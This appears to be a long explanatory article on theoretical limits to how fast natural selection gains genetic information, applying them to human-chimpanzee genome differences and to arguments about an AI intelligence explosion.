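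The third level is the phenotype. If the gene affects height but diet does too, an animal's height is an imperfect guide to its allele, so height carries less information than the genotype. The three levels always come in the same order:

population ≥ genotype ≥ phenotype

A limit on the population's information therefore limits the other two as well.

The measure also works with epistasis. In Peck and Waxman's maximum-epistasis example, counting positions gave 10 million bits, but the final genomes from many random starting points would be nearly as varied as the starting ones. Specifying each of the 17 beneficial changes takes about 24 bits, so the divergence is at most about 400 bits.

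Peck and Waxman prefer their own measure, which they call reproductive information. Suppose someone knows the fitness of every possible type of organism in a given place. Reproductive information is how much less uncertain that person becomes about which type lives there when they take natural selection into account. Peck and Waxman argue that biologists could apply the measure to groups of organisms as well as to individuals.

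### The bound and where the factor of N comes from

The bound on the population's gain in one generation is:

gain ≤ k × N × C bits

N is the population size, and k is the number of selected parents per child, which is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual species in which selection acts on both parents. C, the cost of selection, measures how much fitness varies. It is the average, over the selected parents, of the base-2 logarithm of each parent's fitness divided by the population's average fitness.

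If all individuals are equally fit, C is zero. If only the fitter half breed, each parent has twice the average fitness, so C is one bit. When differences in fitness are small, C is about 0.72 times their variance, so a standard deviation of 10 per cent gives a C of about 0.007 bits.

The proof considers the joint divergence of two successive generations. This equals the first generation's divergence plus whatever selection adds in producing the second. It also equals the second generation's divergence plus a remainder that can't be negative. The gain from one generation to the next therefore can't exceed what selection adds. Producing the second generation takes kN draws of a parent, and selection adds C bits of divergence in each. Because the draws are independent, their divergences add up, so the gain is at most kNC bits.

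The survivor count still matters, but as a limit on C. *Genetic information and biological optimization* (Hledík, 2024) shows that if no individual can leave more than R times the average number of offspring, C can't exceed log₂ R. Haldane assumed that selective deaths are limited to about 10 per cent, which gave a speed limit of 0.14 bits per generation. The same assumption makes C at most 0.14, so the new bound for an asexual population of 10,000 is 1,400 bits per generation.

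### Why weak selection gets more for its cost

A population can get close to the bound only if selection on each gene is weak. Suppose a single useful mutation appears in an asexual population of 100. Without selection, it would have a 1 in 100 chance of reaching fixation. The table uses Kimura's formula for the chance of fixation and adds up the cost of selection over the mutation's whole history, averaged over runs in which it spreads and those in which it dies out.

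| Strength of selection | Chance of fixation | Information gained (bits) | Total cost C | Bits per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% advantage | 2.3% | 0.0089 | 0.000093 | about 95 |
| 3% advantage | 5.8% | 0.081 | 0.00105 | about 77 |
| Only the carrier breeds | 100% | 6.6 | 6.6 | 1 |

The maximum number of bits per unit of cost equals the population size, which is 100 here. In the last row, the allele goes from one copy to the whole population in a single generation. Drift would do that once in 10²⁰⁰ tries, so selection has made the path 664 bits less like drift, which is exactly N times C. But drift would take the allele to fixation by any path once in 100 tries, so the outcome itself holds only 6.6 bits, and almost all the cost of strong selection goes to making fixation faster.

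Kimura and Worden both used models without chance, in which a useful allele always spreads. In effect they analysed the case in the last row, where one unit of cost yields one bit, so their limits were about N times too strict.

Hledík also found an error in Worden's claim that his limit holds for finite populations. Worden's measure of information in the genotype rises whenever a population becomes more uniform. Drift makes finite populations more uniform, so the measure can rise without selection. The limit does hold if there is no recombination and no randomness in how genotype frequencies change.

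Weak selection gains very little information from any one gene, so a fast total rate requires many genes to change at once. A formula in Fruit of Preterition's *Selection As Noisy Channel* gives a rough idea of how much this helps. It treats drift as noise and puts the most that selection can transmit through one allele's frequency at ½ log₂(1 + NV) bits per generation, where V is the variance in fitness. With a population of 10,000 and a variance of 0.04, that is 4.3 bits if a single gene accounts for all the variance. If 1,000 independent genes share the variance equally, each transmits about a quarter of a bit and the total is 243 bits. As the number of genes grows, the total approaches 289 bits, which is N times C. The formula is approximate and comes from a model without sex, but it leads to the same conclusion as the table.

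### Six hundred million bits in a million generations

Hledík and colleagues give an example with an effective population size of 10,000, a k of 2 and a C of 0.03. This C is small, since breeding only from the fitter half gives a C of 1. The bound is then 2 × 10,000 × 0.03, or 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations it allows 600 million bits (75 megabytes), a tenth of what the human genome can store.

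They think this probably didn't happen. Some of the selection was probably strong, and strong selection gains information less efficiently. The direction of selection may also have changed, undoing earlier gains.

Hledík's mathematics gives a further reason. A population that starts in balance between mutation and drift reaches the bound only at a moment when selection is exactly twice as strong as the forces opposing it. Selection meets no opposition when it begins, and the opposition equals it once adaptation is complete. A population might therefore reach the bound briefly, but it could not stay there for a million generations.

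The supply of mutations is also too small. To store the 600 million bits at 2 bits per position, selection would have to put the right base at 300 million positions. If those positions started out random, about 225 million would have to change. At a mutation rate of one in a hundred million per position per generation, drift replaces only about 30 million bases across the human genome in a million generations, most of them without any benefit. Selection can make useful changes more likely to spread, but it would have to do so on a vast scale.

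So real species probably gain well under the maximum of 600 bits per generation. The proof removes the general argument for a limit near one bit, but it does not show how fast any species has actually gained information.

### Keeping 88 bits at very low cost

Maintaining information also requires selection. Even when a population has stopped gaining information, its fitness still varies and C is still above zero. Hledík and colleagues did not find a general bound on how much information a given value of C can maintain, but they calculated the amount for single genes and simulated larger genomes.

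One simulation had 40 individuals with 1,000 genes each, free recombination and a mutation rate of one in 2,000 per gene. Each good allele raised fitness by 1 per cent, which is too little to overcome drift at any one gene in a population this small. The good alleles settled at a frequency of about 67 per cent, compared with 50 per cent without selection, and each gene held only 0.088 bits of information.

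Together, though, the genes held 88 bits. A typical genome had about 670 good alleles, while random genomes have 500, give or take 16, so chance would almost never produce such a genome. The researchers measured this information at the level of the phenotype, here the number of good alleles. Measuring it directly at the population level is infeasible, because even five genes in 40 individuals allow about 10²⁰ possible populations.

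The cost was 0.0012 bits per generation, and selection maintained about 71,000 bits per unit of cost. At the same mutation rate, selection strong enough to remove each harmful mutation as soon as it appeared would maintain only about 1,400 bits per unit of cost.

In a larger simulation with 10,000 genes, the population kept less information at any given cost when there was no recombination. With recombination, strong selection also made maintaining information less efficient, because good alleles were often lost when they happened to share a genome with bad ones. Very strong selection kept less information than moderate selection did.

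For weakly selected, independent genes, the amount that selection can maintain per unit of cost is:

N / (m(1 + 4Nm)) bits

where m is the mutation rate. For a population of 10,000 and a mutation rate of one in a hundred million, this is about a trillion bits, well over a hundred times the capacity of the human genome. Some other factor, such as linkage, epistasis or the length of the genome itself, must therefore set the limit in practice. Hledík and colleagues say that much more work is necessary before anyone can put a figure on the information in a real genome.

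### How the rival counts fit together

The new measure makes sense of the conflicting figures for MacKay's model, in which the fitter half of a sexual population breeds. His formula implies that, early on, the share of correct positions after t generations is about ½ + 0.31t/√G. When an allele's probability differs from one half by a small amount d, its divergence is about 2.9d² bits. Multiplying by the number of positions, G, cancels the G in the first formula and leaves:

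information in one genome ≈ 0.28t² bits

A genome therefore gains 0.28 bits in the first generation, 0.84 in the second and 1.4 in the third. After four generations it holds about 4.5 bits, an average of more than one per generation. The approximation works while t is well below √G. With 10,000 positions, it gives 700 bits after 50 generations, compared with 690 from the exact calculation. The rate peaks at about 60 bits per generation, when about 92 per cent of positions are correct.

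The information in a genome grows slowly at first because it is proportional to the square of each position's lean towards the right allele. MacKay's own measure is proportional to the lean itself, so it starts out far higher.

Both sides in the older dispute had counted something real. Culling half the population does supply one bit as measured by C, which is counted per parent that selection picks. Goetz and Wei Dai's count of survivors is closer to the upper limit for the whole population, which is 1,000 bits per generation if selection picks 1,000 breeders from a very large number of young. Most of those bits never reach the allele frequencies, as Yudkowsky said, but the peak of 60 bits in a single genome is still far more than one bit.

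Worden also objected that MacKay's measure relies on telling the fit bits from the unfit ones, which only a privileged observer could do. The divergence doesn't need such an observer, because it depends on how often each allele turns up with and without selection.

### The price of a bit in fitness

Kimura's link between information and the substitutional load implies that each bit gained requires a minimum loss of fitness. In *The cost of information acquisition by natural selection* (2022), McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues tested this on *E. coli* bacteria with mutations in a gene for RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, and found that the results contradicted Kimura's theory.

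McGee and colleagues replaced his measure of cost with regret, a concept from the mathematics of machine learning. Regret is the gap between how well a learner did and how well it would have done by making the best choice from the start. They treat evolution as a game between a population and its environment, which lets them cover changing environments and cases where a type's fitness depends on how common other types are. Their experiments agreed with the resulting bounds, but the bounds concern the fitness a population gives up while it learns, so the experiments do not test kNC.

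McGee and colleagues also conclude that selection is in the long run an optimal algorithm for the problem that populations face, and that no other algorithm can consistently beat it in general. Such an algorithm can still lose on a particular problem, so this conclusion is compatible with the results in *Evaluating evolution as a learning algorithm* (2022). In that paper, Miller-Dickson, Rose and colleagues simulated selection and drift in a simplified setting where the task is to find out which genotype is superior, and a learner using Bayesian statistics extracted the information faster than selection did.

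### Later extensions

Before the 2022 proof, Bod'ová, Tkačik and Barton (2015) had already argued in *A general approximation for the dynamics of quantitative traits* that the variance in fitness should limit how fast selection can gain information. In *Limits on the evolutionary rates of biological traits*, García-Pintos (2024) derived related limits on how quickly the average of a trait can change, covering mutation and drift as well as selection. A trait can change quickly if both the trait and fitness vary a lot.

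Other work concerns how much information organisms need. Hledík shows that, under certain assumptions, evolution balances fitness against information, so that a bit is worth keeping if it raises fitness by more than about ln 2/(2N), where N is the population size. For a population of 10,000, that is about 0.0035 per cent. Larger populations can therefore keep information that smaller ones would lose to drift.

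In *Long-term evolution of regulatory DNA sequences. Part 2*, Mascolo, Borbély and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to the stretches of DNA that switch genes on and off. Proteins called transcription factors bind to these stretches. The same protein may bind at many places in the genome, so a change in how it binds can reduce the information that selection has to maintain at all of them. Mascolo and colleagues predict that a new way of controlling genes, such as packing DNA tightly to silence it, will evolve when encoding it takes fewer bits than it saves across the genome. In simulations, the arrangements that this theory favours may also be the ones in which working switches evolve fastest from random DNA.

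## How much information separates humans from chimpanzees

Worden estimated that at most about 5 kilobytes of genetic design, roughly two pages of plain text, separate a human brain from a chimpanzee's. His limit for the brain is a tenth of a bit per generation, so that much would take 400,000 generations to accumulate. Smith (2006), in *Information content of human intelligence and life*, reached similar numbers with a different method. He treated the proteins in human cells as an information bottleneck and estimated the blueprint for a human intelligence at 6 or 81 kilobytes, depending on which of two extreme models he used. But he was comparing people with an unintelligent animal, a much larger step than the one from chimpanzee to human.

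In 2022 Worden compared the design information that human evolution added to the brain with everything animal brains had gained before it. Trilobites had complex eyes 540 million years ago, and they would have needed a brain to process what those eyes took in. He allows about 100 million generations since then. At a tenth of a bit per generation, any animal brain could contain at most 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes) of design information. The rapid growth of the human brain took only the last 2 million years, less than 1 per cent of that period. He concludes that people share about 99 per cent of their brain design with other primates, and that the human brain differs mostly in having more circuits, with few new kinds.

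That percentage compares two upper limits, and real brains may contain much less than 10 million bits of design. The conclusion could hold even if the true figure were much lower. If the older design were only 1 million bits, and the human line gained a tenth of a bit in each of 250,000 generations, the addition would still be only 2.5 per cent. An error in the assumed rate of gain would matter far more.

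Worden also concluded that, if there was no time for much new brain design, language must have built mainly on abilities that other primates already had. Worden had earlier claimed that humans had no time to evolve a "Language Acquisition Device", an inborn faculty for learning language. Tim Tyler calls that claim "highly dubious" in *No Speed Limit For Evolution*.

Worden rejects a proposal by Johan Bolhuis, Noam Chomsky and colleagues that a single event within the last 200,000 years gave humans "merge", the operation that lets people build unlimited sentences by combining phrases. He supposes that merge needed 24 bits of new design. With a breeding population of about 10,000, the chance that anyone would have the right design by luck is about 1 in 2,000. He dismisses the proposal by a standard of one in a billion, but 1 in 2,000 is far more likely than that. There have also been several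 thousand generations in 200,000 years, and each could have provided new chances. He adds that anything less than 24 bits would be remarkably little for such an important ability, but he himself thinks human abilities needed remarkably little new design.

### Ceilings for 250,000 generations

The table applies three limits to 250,000 generations, a figure near the middle of the range for the time since the human and chimpanzee lines split.

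| Limit | Bits per generation | Most that selection could add |
|---|---|---|
| Worden's limit for the brain | 0.1 | 25,000 bits (3.1 kilobytes) |
| One bit for the whole genome | 1 | 250,000 bits (31 kilobytes) |
| Hledík and colleagues' bound | 600 | 150 million bits (19 megabytes) |

The last row uses the values from Hledík and colleagues' example, an effective population of 10,000 and modest variation in fitness. This ceiling rises in proportion to the effective population. Yoo and colleagues estimate that the common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos had an effective population of about 198,000. With the same variation in fitness, the ceiling for that population would be nearly 12,000 bits per generation.

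Each ceiling applies to a single line of descent. Chimpanzees have evolved for just as long as humans since the two lines split, so the two living species could differ by twice as much. Only the human half matters for the step from ape to human intelligence, if the common ancestor was about as intelligent as a chimpanzee.

MacKay's square-root rate is missing from the table because it sets no useful limit over this period. His model population would perfect 100 million positions in about 25,000 generations, and 3 billion positions in about 140,000. On these assumptions, the human line had time to perfect its entire genome, so the only limit is the genome's size. In reality, useful mutations would have run out long before that.

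### Tens of millions of differences, mostly neutral

Human and chimpanzee DNA are about 98.6 per cent identical where the sequences align, according to the blog post *Evolution explains the differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes* (2025). Across the whole genome, that makes about 44 million single-base differences, or 22 million for each lineage. At 2 bits per base, the changes in the human lineage could hold 5.5 megabytes of information. If selection had chosen every one of them, the one-bit limit would be wrong by a factor of nearly 200.

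The post argues that neutral mutation explains the differences. N people carry 2N copies of the genome, so a new neutral mutation has a 1 in 2N chance of reaching fixation. Neutral changes therefore reach fixation at the same rate as new mutations appear in a single copy. The post takes this rate to be 100 per generation, which gives 22 million changes over 220,000 generations (about 6 million years).

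However, the estimate of 100 is for a whole person, who has two copies of the genome. At about 30 mutations per copy, the two lines together would have gained only about 13 million differences since the split. Most of the others probably predate the split, because members of the ancestral population already differed from one another. If that population had an effective size of 198,000, two copies of the same stretch of DNA would typically trace back to a shared ancestor about 400,000 generations before the split. Those generations add about 24 million differences, for a total of 37 million. Yoo and colleagues inferred the population size from DNA sequences, so the agreement isn't an independent test, but it shows that mutation and drift can account for most of the difference without selection.

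The complete ape genomes, which include many repetitive regions missing from earlier versions, make the species look less alike than the 98.6 per cent suggests. Yoo and colleagues sequenced 215 chromosomes without gaps and found that between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of an ape genome either fails to align with another species' genome or doesn't match it one to one. These mismatches affect 5 to 15 times as many bases as single-base differences do, partly because repetitive DNA is hard to align.

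One mutation can account for many of those bases. A copying error that duplicates a stretch of 50,000 bases adds 100,000 bits of storage. If selection then carries the duplicate from a single copy to fixation in a population of 10,000, the gain is about 14 bits by Kimura's measure.

Counting bases can also miss information that weak selection has spread thinly over many positions. Hledík and colleagues point out that regions with no detectable selection could together hold considerable information. But they expect regions under detectable selection to hold less than 2 bits per base, because other sequences would often work equally well.

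### How many changes selection chose

Biologists estimate what share of genetic changes were selected by comparing mutations that change an amino acid, one of the building blocks of a protein, with mutations in genes that leave the protein unchanged. If drift alone caused the changes, the ratio of the first kind to the second should be about the same among living people as between species. A higher ratio between species suggests that selection drove some of the amino-acid changes to fixation.

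*Human and Non-Human Primate Genomes Share Hotspots of Positive Selection* cites estimates that selection drove 10 to 20 per cent of amino-acid changes in humans. *Natural Selection and Genetic Diversity in the Butterfly Heliconius melpomene* gives 13 per cent for humans and 57 per cent for fruit flies, whose populations are far larger. *Uncovering adaptive evolution in the human lineage* gives 40 per cent or more, but only within genes already notable for rapid change or signs of selection. Genes with nervous-system functions were unusually common among those with signs of selection.

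Most selected changes probably lie outside genes. Song, Greenberg and colleagues report in *Genomic approaches for understanding the evolution of the human brain* that in several groups of vertebrates, more than 80 per cent of adaptive changes are in DNA that regulates genes. A change in this DNA can affect one tissue at one stage of life, while a change to a protein affects every cell that uses it.

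These shares allow a rough count of the adaptive changes in the human line. If the line has had about one amino-acid change per gene, or 20,000 in all, and selection drove 13 per cent of them, then 2,600 were adaptive. If those are a fifth of all adaptive changes, the total is 13,000, or about one every 19 generations. At 2 bits per base, these changes hold 26,000 bits, or about 3 kilobytes. By Kimura's measure, which gives 14 bits per change, they hold about 23 kilobytes.

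Both totals fit under the one-bit ceiling of 31 kilobytes, even though the general argument for that ceiling fails. The count could easily be off by a factor of several, and it includes only changes that selection carried to fixation. It also covers the whole body, and some of the changes must involve immunity, diet and walking upright, so the brain's share is smaller.

### Human accelerated regions

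One way to find important changes outside genes is to look for DNA that hardly changed in other animals and then changed quickly in humans. Biologists call these stretches human accelerated regions, or HARs. The best-known example is HAR1, which is active in the developing brain. According to *Synthesis, purification and crystallization of a putative critical bulge of HAR1 RNA*, the chimpanzee and chicken versions differ at only two bases, but the human version has gained 18 changes since the split from chimpanzees, when 0.27 would be expected.

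Rapid change in a stretch of DNA suggests selection but doesn't prove it. All 18 changes in HAR1 replaced an A or a T with a C or a G. A bias in how cells repair DNA during recombination can produce this pattern whether or not the new bases are useful.

The number of HARs depends on the definition. Song and colleagues report that early searches found 3,171. A later comparison with 240 other mammals found 312, and one that used many new primate genomes found 1,674. Most seem to be enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase the activity of a gene, sometimes a distant one.

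*Enhancer Function and Evolutionary Roles of Human Accelerated Regions* (Whalen and Pollard, 2022) examines how often the human changes have an effect. Researchers had tested both the human and the chimpanzee versions of 27 working enhancers in mice or fish, and the two versions behaved differently in nine cases. Three laboratory studies had tested the same 441 HARs, mostly in nerve cells or their precursors. The two versions differed in activity in at least two studies for 37 HARs, and in all three for only four. Differences in method explain some of the disagreement. Changes within one HAR can have opposite effects, so a HAR with many changes may work much as it did before.

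In 2025, Xiekui Cui, Yin Shen and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, published a closer study in *Nature* (abstract in Neuroscience News' *Rapidly Evolving DNA May Explain Human Brain Complexity*). The team grew neurons from human and chimpanzee stem cells and chose 20 HARs that seemed likely to control genes in those neurons. They silenced each human HAR and its chimpanzee counterpart in turn, and measured how gene activity changed in individual cells. Some HARs regulated genes differently in the two species. The human version of one HAR weakened the activity of a gene involved in brain development. The team also edited individual bases in another HAR, and linked one human variant to greater activity of the gene *SOCS2* and more growth of neurites, the projections through which neurons connect.

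HARs can account for only a small fraction of the differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes. If all 3,171 HARs had as many changes as HAR1, they would contain 57,000 changes, or 0.13 per cent of the 44 million differences. At 2 bits each, those changes would hold about 14 kilobytes. The university's press release, Gadye's *Human Chromosomes Evolved at Hyperspeed to Give Us Better Brains*, is therefore wrong to say that HARs make up "a big portion of the 1% difference" between the genomes.

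The release also reports that human neurons grew several neurites while chimpanzee neurons grew one, and that chimpanzee neurons with human HARs grew more. Schörnig, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of induced neurons reveals slower structural and functional maturation in humans*, found that chimpanzee and bonobo neurons had a greater total neurite length than human neurons during their first two weeks. Both results can be right, because the number of neurites and their total length are different measures. But comparing species at a single point in time can mislead when one develops more slowly.

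### Small changes to growth and timing

A few bases can greatly change the size of a brain because of how brains grow. Progenitor cells first divide to make more progenitors, and later produce neurons. If each round of division doubles the number of progenitors, one extra round before they switch doubles the number of neurons. A human brain is roughly three times as large as a chimpanzee's, a difference of less than two doublings.

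Liu, Mosti and colleagues (2025) studied an enhancer of this kind, HARE5, in *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis*. Mice with the human version had a significantly larger neocortex, the brain's outer layer, with more neurons. Their neural progenitors renewed themselves more in early development and then produced more neurons. In human and chimpanzee cells, four human-specific base changes, which hold at most 8 bits of information, made the enhancer more active and the progenitors multiply more.

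In *Species-specific chromatin architecture and neurogenesis mediated by a human enhancer*, Mosti, Liu and colleagues (2026) swapped the human and chimpanzee versions of another HAR in organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. Chimpanzee organoids had more progenitors and neurons with the human version, and the reverse swap left human organoids with fewer. Mice with the human version had a thicker cortex with folds in places, whereas a mouse's cortex is normally smooth.

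Even a difference of one base may matter. *3D epigenome of glial cell types in developing human cortex* describes a HAR in which a model predicts that the human version of a single base makes the DNA less accessible in certain progenitors. When the researchers silenced this HAR in human cells, the activity of a nearby gene fell and the cells seemed to multiply more. They silenced the whole region, so the experiment did not isolate the base's effect.

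Whole genes have duplicated too. Song and colleagues count about 100 gene duplications in humans, of which about ten are active, intact and present in every human genome examined. Copies called *ARHGAP11B* and *NOTCH2NL* affect the production of neurons and may have helped enlarge the brain. Two copies of *SRGAP2* affect the branches on which neurons receive signals and may have helped lengthen the period over which neurons mature, which in humans lasts into the third decade of life. *Species-specific maturation profiles of human, chimpanzee and bonobo neural cells* reports that human neurons also developed more slowly than chimpanzee and bonobo neurons, but ended up with longer branches, more points of contact and higher firing rates.

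All these changes act on machinery that already existed. Mice and humans share most types of brain cell, in broadly similar proportions. Pal, Noble and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving the three-dimensional interactome of human accelerated regions*, found 2,963 genes that HARs target in the neural stem cells of both humans and chimpanzees. The enhancer studied in *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* helps human stem cells become neural progenitors. Cells given the chimpanzee or mouse version instead could still do this, though the effect differed from that of the human version, so the human changes modified an enhancer that already worked.

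This supports Worden's view that human brains have many more circuits but few new kinds. It also limits what a small number of bits can show, because the 8 bits in HARE5 enlarge a brain only in an animal whose genome already contains instructions for progenitors, neurons and a cortex. The count leaves out the information in those instructions.

### Effects too small to find

The striking experiments come from a small and selective sample. In one screen that Song and colleagues describe, deleting HARs affected how neural stem cells multiplied in 15 of 409 cases. In another, only 20 of 6,358 stretches of DNA that humans have lost acted as enhancers in stem cells. More than 20 years after the first human genome was sequenced, researchers have firmly linked only a handful of human-specific changes outside genes to any trait. Many changes may have effects too small to detect in the laboratory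 or work only alongside other human changes.

Researchers also don't know whether the human brain evolved through a few changes with large effects or many with small ones. A study of ancient DNA from Europe, which Song and colleagues discuss, shows that small effects can add up. It found 347 places in the genome where selection had acted in the last 10,000 years. Individual variants linked to cognitive traits were not under strong selection, but taken together, variants that raise scores on measures of cognitive performance had become more common. The study covers one region and a short period, but the same process could have operated throughout human evolution.

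For a given variation in fitness, the 2022 bound allows the fastest gains when selection is weak in this way. If selection had added a tenth of a bit at each of 2.5 million positions, the human line would have gained 250,000 bits (about 31 kilobytes), the most the one-bit ceiling allows. Those positions make up less than 0.1 per cent of the genome, and the effect at most of them would be hard to tell from drift. A gain well above 31 kilobytes is therefore consistent with the genomes, although the changes that biologists can attribute to selection don't require one.

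It is even harder to tell how much any change contributed to human intelligence. A mouse with a larger cortex is not necessarily more intelligent, and a change that has little effect in a mouse might have a much larger effect in a brain with the other human changes. Whalen and Pollard note that rules largely forbid taking tissue from chimpanzees for research, so scientists work with cells and organoids, which they can use to study how neurons grow but not to measure how well an ape thinks.

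## How the limit was used in the debate about an intelligence explosion

Yudkowsky used the limit to argue that evolution is a poor designer. He had just quoted the biologist Cynthia Kenyon, who said that one graduate student can achieve in an hour what evolution couldn't in a billion years. The freely rotating wheel, for instance, is known to have evolved only three times. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives a reason to doubt that 3.85 billion years of evolution have put its total output beyond any human designer. If genomes filled up long ago, and evolution has since replaced old information with new, then they don't hold billions of years' worth of accumulated design.

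This argument depends more on the complexity bound than on the speed limit, and Yudkowsky's calculation of that bound failed. But he had other grounds for thinking that engineers can outdo evolution. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he relied on the time a single useful mutation takes to spread. A mutation that raises fitness by a small share s has a chance of about 2s of spreading to the whole population, and if it does, this takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. With a 3 per cent advantage and a population of 500,000, the chance is 6 per cent and the time is 875 generations, or about 22,000 years for an ape. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine a car industry in which every 2 per cent improvement to the engine had only a 4 per cent chance of catching on, and took a thousand generations to do so.

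These formulas hold whether or not selection is limited to one bit per generation. However, they apply to one mutation at a time, and a sexual species can spread many at once. The formulas show that evolution is slow to complete any particular change, but the total rate of change can still be high.

The delay matters most when changes have to come in order. If allele B is useful only where allele A is already common, and C only where B is common, they have to spread one after another. Yudkowsky calls this a limit on serial depth. At 875 generations per step, the 250,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees leave time for about 300 steps in a row, or somewhat more because B can start spreading before A reaches everyone. He thinks this explains why human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains and not like new organs, even if selection on the brain was intense. This argument that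 evolution had little time to redesign the brain is better than Worden's, because it allows any number of independent improvements to spread at the same time.

Evolution also lacks foresight, a weakness unrelated to the limit on bits gained per generation. An engineer can picture a whole wheel and adjust the design before making anything, while evolution needs a series of intermediate forms that are each useful to the animal. Wheels work very well where they have evolved, as in ATP synthase, a rotating molecule that supplies cells with energy. Yudkowsky infers that any improvement that evolution can make should be easier for engineers, although evolution has a head start of hundreds of millions of years.

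One reader of the 2007 essay objected that natural selection can do anything people can do, since it produced people. The reply was that, by the same reasoning, Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist. A process can produce a designer without being able to do the designer's work, which is also why people who hope for AI think its makers need not be as capable as the AI.

### A brain that fits in a small genome

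In the comments, Yudkowsky also argued that the brain's "core learning algorithms" must fit in 25 megabytes, because that was his limit for the whole genome. He accepted that billions of neurons all play a part in an adult brain, and that experience adds more complexity.

This conclusion hardly depends on the one-bit limit. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. A 25-megabyte genome would have one bit for every 500,000 connections, and even if all 3 billion bases mattered, it would have only one bit for every 17,000. Either way, the genome is too small to list the connections one by one, so it must contain general rules for growing a brain and for learning. Because the 25-megabyte calculation fails, those rules could be longer than it allowed, but they would still be far shorter than a description of the finished brain.

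Short does not necessarily mean simple, though. A 25-megabyte program could be very intricate.

Aaronson interpreted the 25-megabyte claim using a result that the mathematician John von Neumann proved in the 1950s. A computer made of unreliable parts can be any size if the error rate stays below a certain threshold, because error-correcting codes can then repair mistakes faster than they occur. Aaronson took Yudkowsky to be saying that evolution never produced this kind of error correction. If so, he wrote, either it should be easier than people expect for computers to surpass billions of years of evolution, or 25 megabytes is "enough for pretty much anything".

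On the first reading, evolution was limited in a way that computers are not. That reading lost much of its support when the simulations showed that a sexual species can protect far more information than Yudkowsky had calculated. The second reading still holds in a weaker form, because it requires only that a fairly small genome was enough to produce people. Estimates of the functional part of the human genome range from 55 to 72 megabytes, which covers the whole body.

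Another reader asked whether the machinery that reads the genome might be more complicated than the genome itself. DNA does nothing without a living cell, just as a short computer program may depend on a large library of existing code. The genome already encodes most of the cell's proteins, so counting the cell as well would add less than the cell's full complexity. But chemistry also does much that no gene has to specify, such as folding a protein into shape. A programmer who wanted to copy the brain's development step by step would have to reproduce those chemical processes too.

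### Short programs that took a long search

In *What Is Thought?* (2004), Eric Baum, one of the computer scientists who tested the Culling algorithm, draws a much less hopeful lesson from the small size of the genome. He describes the mind as a program that evolution compressed into DNA. A short program that correctly handles a huge number of cases has probably captured a real pattern in the world, much as a formula can predict cases missing from a table. Baum thinks this is why minds can cope with situations their ancestors never met.

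Finding a short program that fits a large amount of experience is, in general, extremely hard computationally. Evolution found one by testing vast numbers of creatures over billions of years. If Baum is right, the shortness of the genome reflects how much searching went into it, and researchers with far less computing power should not expect to find an equivalent program quickly.

The one-bit limit would make this objection stronger. If the human line had a breeding population of 10,000 and gained one bit per generation, selection had to test at least 10,000 lives for each bit, or 2.5 billion for the 31 kilobytes gained since the split from chimpanzees. If selection gained information faster, the design would contain more bits, but each would have taken fewer lives to find. A low rate therefore supports the view that the design is small but undermines the view that it took little testing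 to find. Yudkowsky could answer that most of the testing was wasted because evolution searches so badly. That answer depends on evolution's lack of foresight, and the bit count doesn't help show whether it is right.

A related difficulty with Aaronson's imaginary program is that the connections between the few bits the programmer chose and the rest might, he wrote, be too complicated to work out within the lifetime of the universe. He compared a genome to a printout of the file that runs Microsoft Word, which would look like garbage to him apart from an occasional recognisable phrase, even though the rest would still be doing something.

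He then turned this into a mathematical problem. Given a DNA sequence, can a computer efficiently find a nearly shortest series of insertions, deletions, copies and reversals that would produce it? If it can't, knowing that evolution chose only a few bits would help little in recovering them from the finished genome.

At worst, finding those bits would mean guessing whole combinations, with no sign of when a guess was partly right. Evolution's search can't have been that hard, because it found the brain through a series of useful stages. Engineers also don't need to find the same program, since a different one may do the same job. So Aaronson's objection shows that a small number of bits doesn't imply an easy problem, but it doesn't show that AI is hard.

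### Large gains from a small genetic change

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated AI with the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects these posts as a book. By the time of the debate, Yudkowsky was making little use of the information limit. He mentions it briefly in his post "Observing Optimization", while discussing why biologists distrust the idea of evolutionary progress, and admits that he had made mistakes in describing it.

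He relied instead on how recently humans and chimpanzees split. "Surprised by Brains" is a dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic watching early humans, and neither has seen intelligence before. The Skeptic reasons that chimpanzees share 95 per cent of the human genome, so if humans can build on each other's ideas, chimpanzees should do it 95 per cent as well. The Skeptic turned out to be wrong, though the Believer offers only possible explanations, including a feedback loop or a critical threshold in how minds work.

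In the next day's post, Yudkowsky guessed at how one change had led to another. Getting better at modelling other individuals might have helped early humans to model themselves, which might have made language possible. Language might then have brought politics, which would have rewarded those who could outwit their rivals. "We fell up the stairs", he wrote. He did not think that fossils could show the order of events.

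In 2013 he tried to show that evolution had not run into diminishing returns. If each improvement to the brain had been much harder than the last, the later stages of human evolution should have taken much longer than the earlier ones. But it took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. If improvements had become that much harder, chimpanzees might also have had time to evolve a simple form of language while humans were evolving grammar, which was harder.

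Yudkowsky also argues from the growth of the brain. When a species evolves more efficient neural circuits, it can do the same thinking with a smaller brain, or keep a large brain and think more. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and by his figure it is four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He concludes that extra thinking must have kept bringing worthwhile gains in fitness.

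The final step of the argument is recursive self-improvement, which Yudkowsky compares to a nuclear chain reaction. In the first reactor, which started up in Chicago in 1942, each splitting atom caused an average of 1.0006 further atoms to split, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. With an average slightly below one, the reaction would have levelled off. The corresponding question for AI is whether each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of similar value. Human evolution can't provide that number, because better brains did not redesign natural selection. At most, it shows how much intelligence natural selection produced by acting steadily on brains from outside.

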